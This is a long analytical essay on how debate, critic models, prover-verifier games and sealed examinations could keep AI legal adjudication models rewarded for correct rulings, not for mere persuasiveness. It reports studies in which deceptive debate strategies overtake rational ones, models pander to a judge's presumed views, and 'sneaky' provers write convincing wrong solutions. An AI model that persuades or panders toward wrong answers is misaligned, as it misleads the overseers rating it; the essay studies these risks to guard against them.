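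*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment that changed the debaters' instructions. It started with 35 prompts describing debating strategies, in families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, debaters used the prompts to compete, the experiment discarded the weaker half of the prompts, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. One version rewarded prompts for winning, and the other rewarded pairs of debaters for leading the judge to the correct answer.

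The gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts that evolved to win than for truth-rewarded prompts. The prompts that evolved to win also did at least as well on the new questions. Some of the question sets were tiny, though. In one run, a prompt's Elo rating correlated strongly (0.89) with judge accuracy on new questions, but that run had only ten questions, which is too few to conclude much.

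In another run, with 100 questions, the rational strategies led for most of the experiment, until the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. This reversal could be noise, but a developer who had stopped slightly earlier would have concluded that rational argument was the best way to win. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a good trend will continue under more optimization.

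### Why an opponent changes the result

The same improvement in advocacy can make a judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a lead in score into a chance of being chosen, gives a simple illustration. Let the correct argument have a score of $c$ and the wrong one a score of $w$. A debate judge compares the two directly:

$$\text{debate accuracy} = \frac{e^c}{e^c + e^w}.$$

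A consultancy judge sees only one of them. If we treat the missing opponent as an argument with a score of 0, then

$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^c}{e^c + 1} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{e^w + 1}.$$

The first term covers cases where the consultant is right and the judge agrees, and the second covers cases where the consultant is wrong and the judge disagrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $c = 2$ and $w = 0$, and that optimization adds three points to the correct argument and two to the wrong one.

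| | Judge accepts a correct consultant | Judge accepts a wrong consultant | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 88% | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| After optimization | 99% | 88% | 56% | 95% |

Optimization helped the correct argument more than the incorrect one, but consultancy accuracy still fell by 13 points. The correct consultant was already persuading the judge most of the time, so the wrong consultant had much more room to improve. If both scores keep rising, the judge eventually agrees with every consultant, and accuracy falls to 50%. In the debate, only the difference between the two scores matters, so persuasive tricks that work equally well for both sides cancel out.

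Debate still fails if optimization helps the wrong side enough to erase the correct side's lead. If the correct argument starts at a score of 2 and the wrong one at 0, adding two points to the first and four to the second brings both to 4, and the judge has to guess. This is the problem described earlier, in which wrong rulings leave more room for embellishment. An opponent's reply should make such a large gain harder, and the accuracy gains on QuALITY suggest that optimization usually helps the correct side more there.

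Arnesen and colleagues separated some of the reasons for debate's advantage by changing what the judge saw:

- With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the researchers averaged the judge's separate verdicts on a consultant for each side, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants together, which they call double consultancy, it was 75%.
- In debate, where each side could also see and answer the other's opening speech, it was 77%.

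Most of the nine-point improvement came from hearing both sides, and at most two points came from the replies. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, produced judgments as accurate as two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and more rounds didn't help Khan and colleagues' AI judges either. These results count against Irving and colleagues' expectation that refutation would be central, at least for the models available in 2024. More rounds may help human judges, because in a quarter of the debate mistakes that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round.

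Volokh's suggestion that a human judge could read an AI-written opinion for each possible outcome is essentially double consultancy. That would probably be enough in the late-filing case, because the opinion for dismissal would cite the appellate decision even if its author had never seen the rival opinion. It wouldn't be enough if the rival opinion cited an invented later case that overruled the decision, because only somebody who had read the rival opinion could point out that the case doesn't exist.

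Having an opponent during training also seems to change what models learn. Arnesen and colleagues' debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant. The consultant's second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. The researchers also tested both models with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Across versions of the debater, success with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 with success with GPT-4o. For the consultant, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that it had learned some tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

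The models in double consultancy were trained as consultants, and judges didn't become more accurate as those models became more persuasive. A court that showed its panel two rival opinions would get much of debate's immediate benefit. But if the developer had trained the model to write each opinion without an opponent, further training might not improve the panel's decisions.

### When the model chooses its side

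In the standard consultancy experiment, the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. This is harsher than a Henry Test, because an adjudication model picks its own ruling. Kenton and colleagues studied a setup closer to the Henry Test, *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own answer. They compared it with *open debate*, in which one debater argues for its own answer and an opponent defends the other. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

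In open consultancy, judges tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting correct ones. On the reading tasks, open consultancy led to higher overall accuracy, because the consultant was usually right and the judge usually agreed.

Overall accuracy is a misleading guide to which method trains a better model, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rules correctly in 88% of cases. A panel that reads unopposed opinions agrees with 90% of both the correct and the wrong ones, and a panel that watches debates agrees with 80% of the correct rulings and 40% of the wrong ones. The first panel reaches the correct result in about 80% of cases and the second in about 78%. But the first panel rewards wrong rulings as often as correct ones, so its ratings give the model no incentive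 to rule correctly, while the second rewards correct rulings twice as often as wrong ones. So a court that wants the best decisions from a finished model and a developer who wants a training signal could reasonably prefer different procedures.

A model that can choose its side in a debate may choose the side the judge seems likely to favor. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four language models the same moral and political questions several times, with different wording. They kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Then they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's answer, and let the model choose a side.

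In both debate and consultancy, the models tended to pander by choosing the judge's side over their own, but they were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. The judge was another language model instructed to be objective. It never adopted the personality that the debaters had read about, so the experiment can't show whether pandering would persuade a judge who had that personality.

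Carro and colleagues think the persuasiveness result supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That inference is weak for questions with no correct answer, because a model that argues best for its own opinions could just as easily spread a bias it picked up in training. The result is still relevant to the contested cases Volokh designed his test for. If a model argues better for a textualist reading because it already leans that way, a debate between two copies of it may favour textualism whatever the panel thinks.

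GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments and rated those that went against the model's own answers higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. The more persuasive arguments were therefore not the ones rated higher for quality, which supports Volokh's decision to ask whether an opinion led to agreement rather than how well written it was.

In the same experiments, the debater who spoke second had a significant advantage when the two took turns, although Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between taking turns and writing simultaneously. If a challenger replies to a finished opinion, the opinion's author may need a final reply, or both sides may need to write at the same time.

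### Judges who already have a view

Retired judges may have held views on a legal question for decades, unlike readers of an obscure science fiction story, who have no stake in its plot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who had prior beliefs. The researchers recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had GPT-4o argue about each of 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Participants judged each claim before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy.

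| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| Everyone | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |

Debate helped both groups, but its lead over consultancy was statistically significant only for the mainstream judges. Most of that lead came from helping judges keep answers that were already correct. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 39.5% of sessions when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Similarly, a panel member who knows the law could abandon a correct view after reading a persuasive enough opinion that nobody rebuts.

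Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy among judges who were initially wrong and very sure of themselves. It corrected 33% of them, compared with 42% for consultancy, and the difference wasn't significant. These judges are the closest match to a panel member whose long-held view conflicts with a controlling rule.

Judges also remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues scored their confidence with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

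AI judges instructed to imitate particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions. That accuracy would help a developer who needs many inexpensive verdicts. But if the imitations are more accurate than the people, they aren't reproducing the people's mistakes, and a model that wins debates before the imitations might still lose before the people. The researchers tested climate claims only with AI judges, so the evidence on how debate affects people with strong beliefs comes from COVID-19 claims.

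### What a court would share with these experiments

The largest benefits appeared when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the 2022 experiments that found no benefit, the judges could read the text. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, every AI judge did best when it simply read the article. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it had the story, compared with 76% after a debate. A court can give its panel the record, and these results suggest that it should.

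However, those stories were short enough to read in one sitting, and a trial record can run to thousands of pages. If each panel member had to make 200 comparisons to train a grader, and each comparison involved a new case that took a day to read, the work would take most of a year. Panel members in big cases would probably skim the record and rely on somebody to show them the important parts, which would put them in much the same position as the judges who couldn't see the story.

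Other legal disputes depend on how to interpret a few pages that everyone has read. Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden article are a better comparison for these. On those tasks, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate significantly improved the answers of one weak judge, GPT-3.5, but not those of Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. An experienced judge might likewise gain little from hearing two AI advocates argue about a statute. For training, though, the comparison with consultancy matters more, because without a debate the panel would be rating an unopposed opinion.

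Another condition is that the judge must be able to trust the quotations, which a court could ensure fairly easily. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue without quoting the story, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote. The AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the software hadn't verified, despite instructions not to. A court couldn't sensibly ban argument, since someone must explain why an earlier decision does or doesn't cover the facts, but it could automatically remove any quotation that doesn't match a legal database or the record.

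The questions were also more clear-cut than most lawsuits. Researchers offered two answers to each question, exactly one of which counted as correct. The late-filing case fits this format, because the court must either dismiss the suit or allow it. A dispute over the amount of damages doesn't, since both debaters could defend figures that are far too high. The QuALITY experiments also used only questions on which careful readers agreed, which would exclude any case that divides competent judges.

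A panel of retired judges should be more accurate than most of the judges in these experiments. People were more accurate than AI judges in all of Khan and colleagues' comparisons. If the title of a 2026 paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges underestimate how much debate could help a panel. AI judges are also imperfect substitutes for people when they only rate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches. The stronger models ranked speeches in roughly the same order as people did, but usually gave them lower scores. A developer could use such a model to choose between two opinions, but its scores may not show how many panel members would be persuaded.

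Courts have long experience with debate between people, and Michael and colleagues review the main complaints about it. Skilled lawyers win with tricks, wealthy parties can afford more investigation, and each side may hide evidence to surprise the other. Using the same model for both sides, with the same access to the record, removes much of this imbalance. It doesn't resolve the older complaint that two deliberately slanted accounts may not reveal the truth even when combined.

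None of these debate experiments used legal questions. Suttle and Lillis presented opposing legal arguments to AI judges, but they chose appeals on which real judges had disagreed, so their experiment could measure only persuasion, not accuracy. A direct test would use cases that a controlling decision settles. Researchers could give one group of retired judges a single opinion for each case, a second group two opposing opinions, and a third group two opposing opinions with replies. They could then make the advocates more persuasive and see which group's accuracy improves.

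## What other safeguards could tie the rating to correctness?

Debate changes what the panel hears before it rates an opinion. A developer could also change what training rewards, give the panel a different kind of help, or keep the final examination separate from training. These methods don't need two models arguing for opposite rulings, but each depends at some point on cases or errors for which somebody already knows the right answer.

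### Rewarding correct rulings

The most direct remedy is to drop persuasiveness from the reward wherever the correct answer to a case is known. Volokh's test of fact-finding measures accuracy rather than persuasiveness. An AI and several experienced human judges receive recordings of live testimony, along with documents and summaries of forensic evidence. Some witnesses lie, some tell the truth and some are mistaken. The organisers know what happened, either because irrefutable evidence turned up later or because they have held some evidence back. The AI does well if it finds the truth at least as often as the humans do. Volokh meant this as an examination, but a developer could also use the scores as a training reward, so that a persuasive account of the wrong facts would receive no reward.

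For arbitration, Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group agree on test cases, which would supply answers about rulings as well as facts. An answer that both groups accept is unlikely to reflect the bias of either one. But they would probably agree most easily on simple cases, and Volokh acknowledges that they might not agree at all. He would also approve an arbitrator that reached different results, provided both groups found them acceptable on balance. If the groups judge acceptability by reading the arbitrator's awards, however, they are again rating persuasiveness.

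Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, looks for ways to show that an AI judge is more accurate than a human one. His clearest example is a radar system that calls balls and strikes in baseball's top minor league. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even the system's critics concede that it is more accurate. But someone still had to define the strike zone, because umpires usually call a ball on some pitches that clip its edge and are arguably strikes under the written rule.

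Courts have more trouble agreeing on a measure. Supporters of bail algorithms count how many released defendants miss a hearing or get arrested again. Critics reply that people miss hearings because of medical emergencies, and that arrest rates partly depend on where the police patrol. Hasday proposes measuring how well an AI judge matches the decisions of human judges on appeal, which could apply more widely. This would provide many answers, even for contested questions, but appellate courts often uphold a discretionary ruling because it was permissible, not because they would have made it themselves.

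He also argues, based on the Condorcet jury theorem, that an AI that replicates the majority view of qualified judges could be more accurate than a single judge. If each of 11 judges independently has a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But when a case misleads most of the judges, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a model trained to copy it would learn its mistakes.

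Skill on cases with known answers may also fail to carry over to contested ones. Volokh concedes in a footnote that his fact-finding cases aren't entirely representative, since many real disputes have no sure answer. But he asks why we should trust the AI less than humans on ambiguous cases if it does at least as well as they do on the test cases. This is a good reply if the AI hasn't been trained on cases with known answers. If it has, a high score may come from habits that work only on that kind of case. For example, cases in which decisive evidence emerged late probably include many where the original evidence pointed the wrong way. A model trained on them could learn to rule against the side that looks stronger, which would be a bad habit in an ordinary trial.

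Legal rulings raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer rewards correct rulings where the law is settled and persuasive opinions where it is contested. The model can often tell the two apart by checking for a controlling decision. It could learn to follow that decision if there is one, and otherwise to write whatever the panel likes. The developer could then learn nothing from a perfect record in settled cases, such as those about late filings, about how the model handles a dispute over whether a driver was careless. Even if that dispute has no right answer, the developer could still penalise misquoted testimony and invented citations, because those are factual errors.

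A court could instead limit the AI to cases with clear answers. Hasday sketches a system in which human judges decide first and the loser can appeal to an AI judge, but has to pay the other side's legal fees if the AI agrees with the human. That should discourage appeals except where the human has made a clear mistake.

Rewarding only the ruling leaves the opinion unchecked. A draft that dismisses the late suit because the plaintiff seems greedy would get the same reward as one that cites the appellate decision. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, a model's average test score rose from 4.02 to 4.31 when training rewarded only the correct final order, and to 4.77 when it rewarded reasoning about the relevant issues. *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, rewards complete and consistent reasoning as well as the right outcome. An opinion can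 be complete in form and consistent but still omit a precedent, so JPO's rewards for reasoning would need a check against the law itself.

A model grader often performs that check, which reintroduces grader error. In the rubric experiment, both rewards came from a language model's verdicts. *Unilaw-R1* also uses a language model's verdicts to reward legal validity, which covers whether cited provisions match the official text. *Closing the Loop* proposes formal verification instead, with tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. This could work well for filing deadlines, because a worked example can state the date of an injury and the last day to sue. But the tests would be only as reliable as the commentators, and they couldn't settle questions on which the commentators disagree.

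### A critic that lists flaws

A critic is a model that reads a draft and lists its flaws. It doesn't have to argue for the other side, so it can flag a bad citation in a correct opinion without claiming that the ruling is wrong. In the late-filing case, a critic with access to a legal database could flag that the draft omits the controlling decision on settlement talks, and a panel member could look up the decision to check whether the criticism is fair.

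In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and to record what it was. Other people then reviewed the summaries, either alone or with eight criticisms from the model. These reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The summaries' authors considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the model's suggestions hadn't led reviewers to accept many more bad objections.

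People with the critic's help still missed more than half the planted flaws. The critic may also have detected problems that it didn't write down. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models could identify a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and no clear evidence that this gap closed as models grew. A panel might therefore want the critic's overall estimate of how likely an opinion is to be flawed, as well as its list of objections.

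Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that an existing critic sometimes missed them. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to score well on a reward model that predicted the overall ratings. This is ordinary RLHF, so the critic could learn to write critiques that merely look helpful. But the contractors knew where the bug was, so they could see at once whether a critique had found it, which made this harder. Critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse.

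CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each example. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They made fewer false claims than the model alone, but more than unaided people.

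The researchers found that longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but also to report more imaginary ones. They could adjust the balance between real bugs and false alarms by changing how much their search method favoured longer critiques, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating.

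False alarms haven't disappeared with newer models, as the factual errors in the AI peer reviews described earlier show. Invented numbers illustrate why this matters for training:

| Panel | Accepts correct opinions | Accepts wrong opinions | Advantage of a correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Critic with few false alarms | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| Critic with many false alarms | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

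Both critics expose the same number of wrong opinions, but the one with many false alarms makes the ratings a worse training signal than they would be with no critic. A court could limit the harm from false alarms by requiring the critic to quote the passage it objects to and the source that contradicts it. A false objection to a legal opinion would often cite an authority that doesn't exist, which software can check.

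McAleese and colleagues measured whether people caught more bugs, but not whether a model trained on the improved ratings wrote better code. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. Training an adjudication model on ratings from a panel with a critic would discourage the omissions that the critic reports, but the model might still learn which ones the critic misses.

A critic helps little when an opinion contains no identifiable mistake. It can point out that a negligence opinion misstates the driver's speed, but if the facts are right and the remaining question is whether the driver took a reasonable risk, its objection is just another view. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test complex bugs spread across many lines of a program, which resemble a damages calculation with small errors in several places. And a critic that reads one opinion at a time can't detect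 that a model favours employers across hundreds of cases.

### Opinions that a weaker checker can verify

A correct ruling isn't much use to a panel that can't tell it is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only right answers, their model's explanations were often unconvincing. Similarly, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics for correctness alone. Its solutions were long, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

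Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were correct and also easy to check, and they mention judicial opinions as an example of why clear reasoning helps people trust a decision. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
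2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the successful tricks, to the verifier's training data and start another round.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and people could check its solutions just as accurately. Surprisingly, although the game used no human ratings, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that result came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

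One of their variations closely resembles training for the Henry Test, because it rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then retrained the verifier on solutions that included the ones it had misjudged. The verifier generally took longer to fool in later rounds, but people's accuracy at checking the solutions didn't change significantly, though this last result also comes from the flawed pilot study. Even in this variation, the researchers used known answers to correct the verifier after every round, whereas a panel's ratings would normally go uncorrected.

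The game made the model less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier result at about 60% correct, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. They avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator, while their version of the original method got 22.3%. They didn't ask people to check the solutions, so it isn't known whether the translations were easier for humans to follow.

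A court system could copy this arrangement by training one model to decide cases correctly and another to write the opinions. Volokh would have no objection in principle, since he doesn't require an opinion to explain how the program reached its result. The arrangement is risky when the first model is wrong, because in Kim and Lee's theory the translator must then argue for the wrong answer as convincingly as it can. The method relies on the verifier to have learned to reject such arguments. If the verifier failed to notice that there was no controlling decision, it would let the translator write a well-organised opinion that allows the late suit.

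The mathematical results may not carry over to law, mainly because a legal opinion can omit facts or law that matter. A grade-school math problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so the verifier only has to follow the reasoning. A legal verifier would also need the case record and the relevant law. Without them, it could judge only how complete an opinion looks. With them, it could learn from sneaky opinions that leave out authority, and the prover could learn to write helpful ones that state the dates, quote the rule and link each quotation to its source.

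The verifier must also be the right size. The game worked when the verifier had about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best settings for these cases.

Their method needs known answers to train the verifier, so it won't work for contested legal questions unless skills learned on settled cases carry over. They hoped for that kind of generalisation but didn't test it. They also note that some judgments, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words. A finding that a witness was lying may similarly rest on tone and expression, in which case a checker couldn't verify it from the opinion alone, however clear the writing.

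### Keeping the examination separate from the training

A court system may have little control over how a developer trains a model, but it can control the examination. It should use sealed cases that the developer and the model have never seen, because a language model may have read published decisions. It should also appoint panel members whose ratings no developer has used. Kirchner and colleagues took a similar precaution by training their prover and verifier on separate sets of problems.

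A fresh panel removes any advantage the model gained by learning particular people's tastes, but it may share the old panel's blind spots. The organisers can measure these blind spots by planting errors. In a procedure modelled on Saunders and colleagues' experiment, one lawyer writes an opinion with a deliberate flaw, records the flaw, and adds the opinion to those the panel rates. The share of these flawed opinions that the panel accepts estimates its false positive rate.

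An experienced clerk's planted errors may be easier to notice than those of a model trained to persuade, such as the subtle errors in Wen and colleagues' programming task. So the organisers should also have the adjudication model write some of the flawed opinions, by instructing it to defend a ruling they know is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggest using their sneaky prover to produce subtle errors for training critics.

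The result can then become a condition for passing. In the earlier illustration, a model went from failing to passing when the panel's agreement with its wrong opinions rose from 30% to 50%. A rule that a model passes only if the panel rejects at least 70% of its flawed opinions would have reversed the incentive, because the more misleading model would fail.

Estimating the panel's false positive rate reliably takes a fair number of planted errors. If the panel accepts 12 of 40 flawed opinions, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. When competent judges disagree about which ruling is right, the organisers can still plant a misquotation or leave out a fact, but they can't plant a wrong ruling.

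Even a well-designed examination loses its value if a developer can keep retaking it. A model that deserves to fail may pass because it happened to draw easy cases or a generous panel. If the chance of a lucky pass is $p$, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 5\%$, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one lucky pass |
|---|---|
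| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

If the cases or panel members overlap, the attempts are less independent, which slows the growth. But a developer who sees the scores can also make the model more persuasive between attempts, which makes the examination part of the training.

The 5% figure may be optimistic with only ten cases, as in Volokh's basic design. If the pass mark is eight cases out of ten, a model with a 70% chance of persuading the panel in each case would pass on its first attempt about 38% of the time, even though its long-run average is below the mark. With 100 cases and a pass mark of 80, the same model would pass only about 2% of the time.

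Requiring every model that passes to take a second sealed examination, with new cases and a new panel, would be a better rule than only limiting each developer to one attempt. If twenty developers each entered a model that deserved to fail, and each model had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed a single examination would be 64%. If the results of the two examinations are independent, each model's chance of passing both is 0.25%, and the chance that any of the twenty does so falls to about 5%.
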